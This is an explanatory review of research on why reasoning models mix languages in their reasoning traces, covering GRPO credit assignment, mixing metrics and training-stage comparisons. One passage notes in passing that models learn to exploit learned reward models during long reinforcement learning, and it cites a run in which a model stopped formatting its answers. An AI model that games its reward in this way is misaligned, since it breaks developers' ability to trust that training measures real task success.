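# Why reasoning models mix languages: the proposed causes and the evidence for each

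## How reasoning models are trained and what language mixing is

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its work before it answers. This written work is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Language mixing occurs when the trace includes a language other than that of the prompt, without a request for it. The best-known cases are two Chinese models, QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in early 2025. Both sometimes use Chinese and English in the same trace. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations range from the languages of the training text to how the model is rewarded during training.

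*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from QwQ-32B-Preview. The problem, written in English, is to find the value of 56 Drinkets in Trinkets when one Trinket is worth 4 Blinkets and 3 Blinkets are worth 7 Drinkets. The model reasons in chatty English, finds that a Trinket is worth 28/3 Drinkets, divides 56 by 28/3, and gets 6. Its next line is 一致的结果是6 Trinkets ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets"). It then returns to English and repeats the result. The final answer, 6, is correct.

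Nothing in the question called for Chinese. The Chinese line appears after the hard part of the problem is done and adds nothing to the solution. The model doesn't comment on switching into Chinese or back, and it uses the coin's English name inside the Chinese sentence. Li and colleagues call such changes code-switching, a term from linguistics that originally describes bilingual people alternating between their languages.

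### Tokens, scripts and languages

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a fixed piece of text, often a common word and sometimes only a fragment of one. The tokenizer cuts all text into tokens before the model processes it. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the English word "undefined" is one token, while the two Chinese terms Li and colleagues compare it with, 无意义 and 未定义, take two tokens each. Some Chinese characters are split across two tokens, neither of which is a character on its own.

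At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which includes both Chinese and English tokens. The software then either samples a token according to those probabilities or picks the most likely one. No setting fixes the output language. A trace stays in English because, after a stretch of English, English tokens have nearly all the probability. A single token from another language is therefore enough to start a switch. That token becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes more tokens in the same language more likely.

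A script is a writing system, and several languages can share one. English, French and Swahili all use the Latin script. Chinese is written in Han characters, and Japanese combines them with two syllabaries. A program can identify a character's script from its Unicode number, but telling French from English takes a statistical detector, which may make mistakes on short or technical lines. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) restricted models' output by script rather than by language, because tokens of different scripts do not overlap, while languages with a common script share many tokens. An experiment of this kind cannot detect a switch from French to English.

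### From pretraining to checkable rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's parameters so that each token that actually came next in the text becomes more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the base of DeepSeek's reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of them Chinese or English. A model at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it.

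Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token objective to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. People select or write these responses to be readable, so the responses are mostly in one language, as Li and colleagues point out.

Learning from human preferences usually comes next. People compare responses and choose the better one, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes highly scored responses more probable. Raters can choose against a half-Chinese reply to an English question, so this stage can discourage language mixing.

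Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a human or learned judge. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer; for a coding problem, it runs the code against test cases. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward as binary, given when the checker verifies the extracted answer. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a trace in clear English earns the same reward as one in three languages if both end in the right number.

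Most reasoning models go through several of these stages, which makes it hard to say what each one contributed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest case because DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to the pretrained base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to placing the reasoning between the required tags. Each problem came with an instruction to reason first and then answer, with no language specified. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek treated this as a defect and trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, with readable example traces and an added reward for staying in one language.

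### What the training update reinforces

The algorithm behind R1-Zero, and behind much of the later work, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the current model writes a group of traces: 64 in that first paper, 16 for R1-Zero, 8 in the experiments of Dobler and colleagues. The checker gives each trace a reward r. GRPO then converts the reward into an advantage:

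A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean acts as a baseline, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as an estimate of the reward the model can expect on this problem. A trace therefore has a positive advantage if it did better than usual and a negative one if it did worse. Dividing by the standard deviation puts problems with different spreads of reward on a common scale. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in traces with positive advantage and lowers it in traces with negative advantage.

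With an outcome-only reward, every token in a trace receives the same advantage, so a filler word or a stray line of Chinese gets the same credit as the algebraic step that solved the problem, whether or not it helped. GRPO makes two adjustments, but neither depends on what a token contributed. It clips updates that would change a token's probability too much at once, which is part of the reason the actual change in probability can differ from token to token. The original objective also divides by the length of the trace, so a token in a long trace has less weight than one in a short trace.

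*DeepSeekMath* also tested a finer scheme called process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after it. Tokens in the same trace can then receive different credit. Most RLVR research relies on rule-based outcome rewards alone, according to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025). DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to train R1-Zero because models learn to exploit them during long reinforcement learning. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a model trained on the scores of a fixed step-level reward model stopped putting its answers in the required box, and its accuracy fell by 0.365, to 0.043. Adding the outcome reward back did not prevent the collapse. This result comes from one reward model in one set-up, but it helps explain why uniform credit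 remains normal practice.

Suppose, for example, that a model writes 16 traces for one English problem, and each correct trace gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. Four of the traces mix in some Chinese, and three of those are correct. The other twelve are entirely in English, and four of those are correct.

Seven of the sixteen traces are correct, so the mean reward is 7/16 = 0.4375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.4375 × 0.5625, or about 0.496. A correct trace has an advantage of (1 − 0.4375)/0.496, about +1.13, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.4375)/0.496, about −0.88. The average advantage is (3 × 1.13 − 0.88)/4, or +0.63, for the four mixed traces and (4 × 1.13 − 8 × 0.88)/12, or −0.21, for the twelve English ones. A reward for correct format would not change these numbers as long as all sixteen traces received it, because subtracting the mean cancels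 any constant added to every reward.

The update therefore makes the mixed traces and their Chinese tokens more probable on average, including the token that began each switch. The model becomes slightly more likely to switch at a similar point in a similar problem. Each update has a tiny effect, but R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps with 32 problems in each, and small changes in the same direction accumulate. The reward did not depend on language, and the model shifted toward mixing because the mixed traces had a higher success rate than the group. The average advantage of any subset of traces is its success rate minus the group's, divided by the standard deviation. For the mixed traces that is (0.75 − 0.4375)/0.496, again +0.63.

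GRPO therefore does not inherently favor mixing. If only one of the four mixed traces had been correct and six of the twelve English ones, the group mean would have been the same, but the mixed traces would have had an average advantage of −0.38 and the update would have discouraged switching. If mixed and English traces succeed at the same rate, the average advantage of each kind is zero. If all sixteen traces are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on language. Once every trace in a group is mixed, the advantages still sum to zero, and there is no unmixed trace for the update to reinforce.

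A positive average also does not prove that Chinese helped. If language made no difference and the seven correct answers fell at random among the sixteen traces, at least three of the four mixed traces would have correct answers about 19% of the time, and the update would be the same as if Chinese had helped.

Variants of the algorithm change the size of these numbers more than their direction. *AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) uses Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the averages in the example become +0.31 and −0.10. Many training recipes also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which in principle preserves its earlier language behavior. DeepSeek used a weak penalty for R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Dobler and colleagues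 left the penalty out.

### Four kinds of mixing

Papers on language mixing use overlapping terms for at least four different events, and an explanation of one may be of little use for another.

The smallest form of mixing is a foreign word or phrase inside a sentence. In another trace from Li and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview converts a point to polar coordinates in Chinese and writes that a formula fails at x = 0 "因为除法会undefined" ("because the division becomes undefined"). The grammar is Chinese, and only the word "undefined" is English. Technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" appear in the same way.

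In back-and-forth switching, a more extensive form of mixing, the trace changes language many times. Later in the polar-coordinate trace, a sentence starts in Chinese and continues with a full English clause about the values of x and y, and the next line is in Chinese again. Here the trace uses English grammar as well as English vocabulary.

A model can switch entirely to another language partway through a trace, as when QwQ-32B-Preview gets stuck in Chinese, changes to English and stays there. It can also use another language from the first word, as when the user asks in Telugu and the whole trace is in English. Ki and colleagues call this language collapse and usefully distinguish it from switching mid-trace. Such a trace contains only one language, but it counts as language mixing under the definition above because that language is not the prompt's.

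A final answer in the wrong language is separate from language mixing in the reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues found that answers mostly stay in the prompt's language even when the trace doesn't, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model may both reason and reply in English when the query is in neither English nor Chinese.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, classify language-mixing events inside the trace by form, on a scale from a single word through phrases and sentences to the entire trace. They also use the linguistic concept of a matrix language, the language that supplies the syntax of a mixed sentence. In practice, they identify it as the language with the most tokens.

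### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure is the number of switches per problem. Li and colleagues remove formulas, digits and Greek letters, then count the places where the text changes from Chinese characters to Latin letters or back. They also exclude single letters, function names such as "sin" and labels such as "ABC", which would otherwise be counted as English in almost any Chinese solution. These rules suit a Chinese-English model working on mathematics, but with other languages they would count French or Spanish as English, and the characters that Japanese borrowed from Chinese as Chinese.

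Language entropy measures how evenly a text is divided among languages. Wang and colleagues split each trace into lines, use a detector to assign each line a language, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is each language's share of the lines. The entropy is zero when all lines are in one language and grows as the shares even out. Because the detector labels whole lines, it misses a single foreign word. It is often less than 50% confident about thoroughly mixed lines, in which case Wang and colleagues label them "unknown". They also average the shares over a dataset before computing the entropy, so a dataset in which half the traces are wholly French and half wholly English would score high even though no trace switches languages.

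DeepSeek uses a target-language word ratio, the number of words in the intended language divided by the total number of words in the trace. Every foreign word lowers the ratio, regardless of where it appears. Top-language consistency is a cruder measure, in which a detector identifies the main language of the whole trace and the trace passes if that is the intended language. Dobler and colleagues similarly sort traces into exclusive groups, such as traces in the prompt language and traces in English.

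An invented trace shows how much these measures can differ. The prompt is in Russian, and the trace has ten lines of ten words each, with twenty of the hundred words in English. In one arrangement, an isolated pair of English words sits in the middle of each line, with Russian on either side, and the detector still labels every line as Russian. In another, the English words make up the last two lines. For comparison, the final row of the table shows a wholesale move, with all hundred words in English.

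| Position of the English words | Switches | Line entropy (bits) | Russian word ratio | Top language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two isolated words in every line | 40 | 0 | 0.80 | Russian (passes) |
| The last two lines | 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Russian (passes) |
| The whole trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | English (fails) |

The scattered version has the worst switch count of the three but a perfect entropy score. The word ratio does not distinguish it from the version with two English lines at the end. A trace entirely in the wrong language gets a perfect score on both switch count and entropy, and only the word ratio and the top-language test detect the problem. None of the four measures would detect an answer in the wrong language if they were applied only to the trace.

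Lin and Jurgens avoid part of the problem by reporting share and density separately. Their M-Index depends only on how evenly the words divide between languages, from 0 for one language to 1 for equal shares. It is 0.47 for both partly Russian versions. Their I-Index is the fraction of neighboring word pairs that differ in language. It is 0.40 for the scattered words and 0.01 for the two final lines. Ki and colleagues combine a check on lines with a check on words in a score called the language confusion pass rate. The word check looks only for English, so it could miss scattered Chinese words in a Russian trace.

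The choice of measure has changed results on real models. Ki and colleagues tested M-Thinker, a small model whose developers rewarded it for matching the language of the question. On mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, its language confusion pass rate was 0.1%, compared with 51.9% for the model they used as an untrained baseline. They attribute the low rate to heavy code-switching within the traces, which can't be detected by checking only a trace's top language.

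The ranking of DeepSeek's own two models also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues gave both models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.39 switches per problem and R1-Zero only 0.21, so by this count R1 mixed languages more, even though it was meant to fix the mixing. But the share of tokens outside the prompt language was 0.38% for R1 and 0.82% for R1-Zero. R1 switched to English often but briefly, while R1-Zero rarely left Chinese but wrote more English when it did. That English could have come in long stretches or in a few traces that were English from the start, and we cannot tell which from these averages.

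## When and where mixing appears

How often a model mixes languages depends on the language of the prompt, the kind of problem and the model's training. Several of these patterns are hard to reconcile with explanations that seem plausible at first.

### The language of the prompt

Wang and colleagues compared traces from 12 reasoning models across prompt languages. They tested DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, QwQ-32B, three Qwen3 models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. One of their two datasets consists of knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to translate the English puzzles into Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The other covers 18 subjects from a multilingual version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

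On the puzzles, English prompts produced traces almost entirely in English, and Chinese prompts produced traces mostly in Chinese. Traces for prompts in the other four languages included English, Chinese or both. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the six smaller models, responded to Arabic prompts in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, although the language detector may have mistaken some Arabic for Persian, which uses the same script.

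DeepSeek-R1 did not always mix languages more when prompted in a language other than English or Chinese. Its language entropy was 0.48 with French prompts and 0.22 with Hindi, compared with 0.08 for Chinese and 0.02 for English, but it was only 0.06 for Arabic and 0.01 for Japanese. These low scores do not show that the model stayed in the prompt's language, because traces written entirely in English would also score low.

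Mixing also depends on which of the two dominant languages the question is in. Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, once in Chinese and once in English. The model mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese versions and 0.6% (three) of the English ones. The Chinese line in the Drinkets problem is therefore an example of the rarer case, in which Chinese appears in the response to an English question. Li and colleagues conclude that English is the model's preferred language for reasoning.

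The language that takes over is sometimes Chinese rather than English. Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models with prompts in 18 languages. English prompts usually led to no mixing, and prompts in most other languages led to traces with English as the matrix language. With Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts, the matrix language was often Chinese. These three languages are unrelated to Chinese and to one another, and they use different scripts, so similarity between languages does not explain the use of Chinese. The result pools all 15 models, so a few that use Chinese especially often could account for much of it.

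Some recent models hardly alternate between languages because they reason in a language other than the prompt's from the start. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, examined traces on translated competition mathematics and on questions about regional knowledge, and found that the models almost always reasoned in English, even when they answered in the language of the question. An explanation of scattered English words in a Chinese trace may not apply to these models, because their traces contain little of the prompt's language.

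### Harder problems and technical subjects

Wang and colleagues varied the difficulty of their puzzles by using between two and eight characters. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's average accuracy fell from 69% to 36% over that range. Language entropy mostly rose with the number of characters, across models and prompt languages.

The exam questions show a similar trend. For the same model, entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the corresponding figures were 0.51, 0.74 and 0.84. The increases were smaller in the sciences. In chemistry, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's entropy was 0.21 at both the high-school and college levels.

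Entropy was also higher in the nine scientific and mathematical subjects than in the other nine, which included philosophy, sociology and management. Difficulty does not explain this gap, because accuracy did not differ clearly between the two groups. Part of the gap could come from the measurement, because the detector gives an uncertain label to lines that are mostly symbols, and mathematics traces contain many of them. If the entropy calculation counts "unknown" as another language, formulas alone will raise the score. The puzzles involve much less notation, so this problem is less likely to explain the trend found there.

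Harder problems also produce longer traces, which have more places to switch languages. Li and colleagues checked for this length effect in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese prompts, after removing formulas. Switches per token and the share of English both rose slightly as traces got longer, so length explains some of the increase in total switches but not all of it.

Shafique and Marchisio (2026) report the largest changes, in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*. They tested models in eight languages on PolyMath, a benchmark with four levels, from school mathematics to the hardest olympiad problems. They instructed the model in each prompt to think and answer in the language of the question. They measured top-language consistency, where a low score means that whole traces switched to another language despite the instruction.

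Some models kept to the requested language at every level, while others did so at none. Phi-4-mini-reasoning stayed at about 100% in English even as its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned mainly in Arabic when asked to. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's use of the requested language fell gradually in Russian, from 97.1% to 86.7%, but dropped sharply between one level and the next in five of the eight languages. The table shows three of these sharp drops, all between the low and medium levels.

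| Prompt language | Traces in that language, low → medium | Accuracy, low → medium |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

Accuracy rose although the problems were supposed to be harder. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model did better because it had switched to a language it reasons better in. That is plausible, especially for Swahili, but the problems also changed. The low level includes everyday word problems, while the medium level draws on high-school and university mathematics. More formal wording could have prompted the switch to English and also made the questions easier for a model with weak Swahili to understand. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to keep the problems the same and change only the language of the trace.

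OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced 99.7% of its traces in the requested language for English and 99.4% for Russian, but only 11.3% for Chinese and 0.4% for French, averaged over the four levels. Script cannot be the deciding factor here, because French shares the Latin script with English, while Russian uses Cyrillic.

The choice of language can also change without further training. Shafique and Marchisio quantized the models, storing each parameter in four bits. One quantization method raised OLMo's consistency in Chinese from 11.3% to 44.2%, while its accuracy in Chinese fell from 54.0% to 49.3%. The same method lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's consistency in Russian from 88.9% to 61.4%. Since small rounding errors can have this much effect, the models were probably already close to switching languages on many of these problems.

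Final answers follow the prompt's language more often than traces do, but this too depends on the model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training signals that focus on the answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fits that account, with at least 90% of its answers in the requested language for all eight languages at PolyMath's top difficulty level. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell below 90% in six languages and OLMo-3-7B-Think in seven. On Chinese problems, the share of OLMo's answers written in Chinese fell from 77.6% at the low level to 13.9% at the medium level, although its traces were mostly in another language at both levels. The three models without a reasoning stage had no comparable drops.

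### What changes across training stages

Li and colleagues used MATH500 to compare models from successive stages of training. The table below shows their results for Chinese prompts, with one column for English prompts. "Tokens per switch" is the average number of tokens between language changes, so a lower number means more frequent switching.

| Model | Stage | Problems with mixing | Tokens per switch | Tokens outside Chinese | Mixing with English prompts |
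|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 191 | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
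| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language consistency reward | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

In the Qwen models, mixing is present after pretraining, falls with fine-tuning on readable responses and rises again with RLVR. Li and colleagues identify RLVR as the critical stage, but this conclusion depends heavily on QwQ-32B-Preview. The later QwQ-32B mixes languages on twice as many problems as the pretrained model, but its traces are also more than three times as long. Per token, it switches only slightly more often than the pretrained model, and a smaller share of its text is not in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have added some language constraint to the later model.

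The DeepSeek models fit the conclusion less well. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which is the clearest test of RLVR, directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and mixing fell from 32.2% of problems in the base model to 10.9% in R1-Zero. Li and colleagues disregard the base model's figure because that model produces irrelevant text and often fails to stop. This is reasonable, but it leaves R1-Zero without a baseline. DeepSeek-V3 cannot serve as one, since DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 from the base model, not V3.

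R1-Zero also mixed languages on fewer problems than R1 (10.9% against 27.1%), contrary to DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues say this may be because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's training traces at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If an English token had a 0.1% probability at each of 2,000 positions in a Chinese trace, sampling would produce it at least once in about 86% of traces, while greedy decoding would never produce it.

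Greedy decoding could explain a low figure for R1-Zero, but Li and colleagues used it for R1 too. It would explain the reversal only if R1-Zero's switches usually start with an improbable token and R1's with a probable one, which nobody has shown. Comparing both models at temperature 1 would be a simple test, but Wang and colleagues left R1-Zero out of their study because they lacked computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* calls R1-Zero's mixing occasional, which is compatible with 10.9%, so the surprising result is how much R1 mixed.

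Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary and acknowledge that they have no strictly controlled comparison of training stages. Models with RLVR had usually gone through other stages as well, so the comparison cannot isolate RLVR's contribution. Their checkpoints from a single RLVR run, in which mixing increased as training went on, are more direct evidence of its effect.

### Four causal roles

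*DeepSeek-R1* says that the base model's mostly Chinese and English training text might be responsible for R1-Zero's mixing "when the language consistent reward is absent". The training text made both languages available, and without the reward, training did not discourage mixing them. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that has never seen Chinese will not switch into it under any reward, and a bilingual model would rarely switch if the penalty for mixing were strong enough.

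A cause can therefore contribute to mixing by making the other language available to the model, leaving its use unchecked, rewarding its use, or making its use more common without rewarding it. Most proposed explanations concern only one or two of these roles.

Supply means that tokens of another language have enough probability to appear in the trace. Pretraining text is the obvious source, and Qwen2.5-32B mixed languages on 14.8% of Chinese problems before any later training. An internal preference for English or example traces that contain two languages could raise the probability of English tokens further.

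Fine-tuning on responses in one language seems to reduce mixing, judging by the low figures for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3. An outcome-only reward does nothing to discourage it. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 were trained with a language consistency reward to suppress mixing, as R1 was. Such a reward can only correct mixing for the prompt languages used in training. R1's reinforcement learning problems were all in Chinese or English, so the reward could not correct traces for French or Hindi prompts, where Wang and colleagues found the most mixing in R1.

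QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 77.4% of Chinese problems but only 0.6% of English ones. A lack of restraint permits mixing but doesn't explain this difference, because the model and its training were the same in both cases. Something else must make the model more likely to switch to English when reasoning in Chinese than to Chinese when reasoning in English.

Mixing counts as rewarded here when it causes traces to succeed more often. GRPO then reinforces it because it helps. A switch might bring in a language in which the model reasons better, or a shorter encoding might let the model finish before it reaches its token limit. Correlations between mixing and accuracy are only weak evidence that mixing helps, and they disagree. *x1* (2026) describes a model that adapts its thinking language to the task. On translated competition problems, its responses had a net benefit of 0.85% when they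 mixed more than those of the model it was built from, and 0.11% when they mixed less. On easier problems, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. Lin and Jurgens found no significant relation between the density of switches and accuracy across 15 models.

Mixing can also spread without improving the answer, because GRPO credits every token in a successful trace. It can spread through imitation too, since a small model trained on a larger model's traces copies their language along with their mathematics. Wang and colleagues found more mixing in such models than in the same models before this training.

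| Proposed cause | Role | What it leaves unexplained by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Languages of the pretraining text | Supply | Why mixing increases in later training |
| Internal working language | Supply | Why many traces stay in the prompt's language |
| Shorter encodings | Reward, if shorter traces succeed more often | Switches into a language that needs more tokens |
| Rewards that ignore readability | Lack of restraint | Why English replaces Chinese far more often than the reverse |
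| Switches that help reach the answer | Reward | Mixing before reinforcement learning |
| Tokens reinforced by accident | Spread without reward | Why separately trained models favor the same languages |
| Bilingual training examples | Supply and spread without reward | Mixing in R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning examples |

Explanations with different roles can all be true of the same model. Pretraining could be the source of the English, an outcome-only reward could fail to discourage it, and useful switches could then make it more common. Two explanations with the same role may also be steps in one process, since a model could learn an internal preference for English from its pretraining text. Explanations compete when they are meant to account for the same increase. Useful switches and accidental reinforcement are competing explanations for any rise in mixing during RLVR, because the training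 update looks the same in both cases.

If RLVR only removed the restraint that fine-tuning had added, switching should return to roughly the rate of the pretrained Qwen model, about 1.5 switches per thousand tokens. QwQ-32B is close to that, at 1.7, so a loss of restraint could be enough to explain its switching. QwQ-32B-Preview is at 4.6, and its extra switching needs a further cause, which could be a reward for useful switches, accidental reinforcement or bilingual examples in its training data.

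## The mix of languages in pretraining

*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's own paper on the models, attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to a base model trained on several languages, "especially English and Chinese". It also suggests that R1 may reason in English when the question is in a third language because the base model mostly works in English and Chinese and so may reason better in those two.

These are separate claims. A base model trained on English and Chinese can write both, which explains why both can appear in one trace. If it also gets better results in those two languages, reinforcement learning has a reason to favor them over French or Thai. Put together, the claims make an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

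1. A model reasons best in the languages that make up most of its pretraining text.
2. Reinforcement learning makes a model's existing successes more frequent and adds little that is new.
3. Reinforcement learning therefore moves traces toward the best-represented languages, even when the prompt is in another one.

"Best-represented" hides a complication, because the pretraining text affects both how often a model writes in a language and how well it reasons in it. Suppose a model answers Ukrainian questions either in Ukrainian or in English. Let q be the share of English traces, and let s_E and s_U be the success rates of English and Ukrainian traces. The expected reward is q·s_E + (1 − q)·s_U. If training can adjust only the log-odds of writing in English, ln(q/(1 − q)), then the slope of the expected reward with respect to those log-odds is

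q(1 − q)(s_E − s_U)

The difference in success rates sets the direction of the change, but the speed also depends on q. With a difference of 0.3, the slope is 0.003 when 1% of traces are in English, 0.027 at 10% and 0.075 at 50%. A model that almost never answers Ukrainian questions in English could therefore keep writing in Ukrainian for a long time, even if it would get more answers right in English. Once English traces become fairly common, the shift speeds up. Real training adjusts billions of parameters, so this is only a rough guide.

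### Training on translated arithmetic

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. It then trained three small instruction-tuned models with GRPO, separately in each language, and rewarded only correct answers. The models were OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion.

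The table shows the results on translated test problems. Subtracting the reported changes from the final figures gives the values before training. On the original English problems, accuracy before training was 70.8% for OLMo 2, 80.1% for Llama and 73.9% for Qwen.

| Model | Prompt language | English words before | Words in prompt language, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
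| OLMo 2 | Chinese | 7.1% | 75.8% → 0.3% | 25.5% → 59.8% |
| OLMo 2 | Japanese | 16.9% | 86.2% → 2.3% | 7.2% → 52.6% |
| OLMo 2 | Korean | 5.2% | 93.7% → 14.3% | 6.6% → 46.5% |
| OLMo 2 | Thai | 9.5% | 81.7% → 1.4% | 2.5% → 29.7% |
| OLMo 2 | Ukrainian | 6.0% | 75.8% → 0.3% | 7.4% → 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Chinese | 8.8% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 62.0% → 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | Japanese | 2.8% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 56.0% → 62.6% |
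| Llama 3.2 | Korean | 7.6% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 46.8% → 61.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | Thai | 6.1% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 58.3% → 74.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | Ukrainian | 16.0% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Chinese | 7.9% | 92.3% → 92.9% | 62.1% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Japanese | 1.5% | 96.5% → 95.8% | 35.6% → 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | Korean | 1.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% | 38.7% → 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Thai | 9.4% | 87.2% → 8.3% | 36.6% → 68.3% |
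| Qwen2.5 | Ukrainian | 0.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% |

In seven of the fifteen runs, the prompt's language almost disappeared from the traces and English replaced it. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, collapsed in all five languages, while Llama and Qwen, which their developers describe as multilingual, collapsed in one each. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also stopped reasoning in Chinese and Korean, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept using both.

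The collapsed model seems to use skills it already had in English. Before training on Chinese problems, the larger OLMo 2 solved 46.4% of test problems in both languages and another 35.8% only when the question was in English. Afterward, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English. So most of the gain in Chinese could have come from problems the model already solved in English. But a model doesn't always need English to improve. Llama gained 16 points in Thai with 84% of its words still in Thai.

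### Thai and Ukrainian

Qwen drifted out of Thai but not Ukrainian, and Llama did the opposite. The researchers class both languages as lower-resource and report little drift in Chinese and Japanese, more in Korean and the most in Thai and Ukrainian. The amount of text in each language on the web can't by itself explain opposite results in two models. Qwen's pretraining text might contain more Ukrainian than Thai, and Llama's the reverse, but the researchers did not measure either mix. They judged which models were English-dominant from technical reports and model cards.

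The models' skill in each language before training doesn't explain the reversal either. Qwen was slightly less accurate in Ukrainian, which it kept, than in Thai, which it lost. Llama was least accurate in Korean, which it also kept.

The starting share of English is a better predictor. Among Qwen's five languages, Thai had the most English words before training, and among Llama's, Ukrainian did. This fits the slope formula, since English can spread quickly only if it already appears in some traces. Multiplying the starting English share by the accuracy gap between English and the prompt's language gives at least 3.2 percentage points for all seven collapsed runs and at most 2.5 for the other eight.

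That separation is suggestive, but the margin is narrow and the calculation came after the results. The share of English words is also not the same as the share of English traces. Llama's reported Chinese and English shares add up to more than 100%, and another table in the paper implies that its Ukrainian share was 97.9% before training, not 82.9%. If the higher figure is right, Llama had almost no English before training and the pattern does not hold.

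Changing the sampling method gave firmer evidence. In the original Ukrainian run, the researchers sampled from all of Llama's possible tokens. In another run, they sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability, which removes most unlikely switches. Llama's traces then stayed 81.9% Ukrainian, compared with 0.3% in the original run, and its accuracy was 64.2% instead of 70.9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 had a similar effect. The pretraining text was the same in every run, so it can't by itself determine whether a model switches to English. English must also appear often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

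The training problems also affect which language the model reasons in. After 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen's traces were still 94.0% Korean. When the researchers added harder problems from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, the Korean share fell to 14.5% on GSM8K and to 2.1% on the more difficult MATH500. Accuracy on MATH500 was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% for the model trained only on the easier problems.

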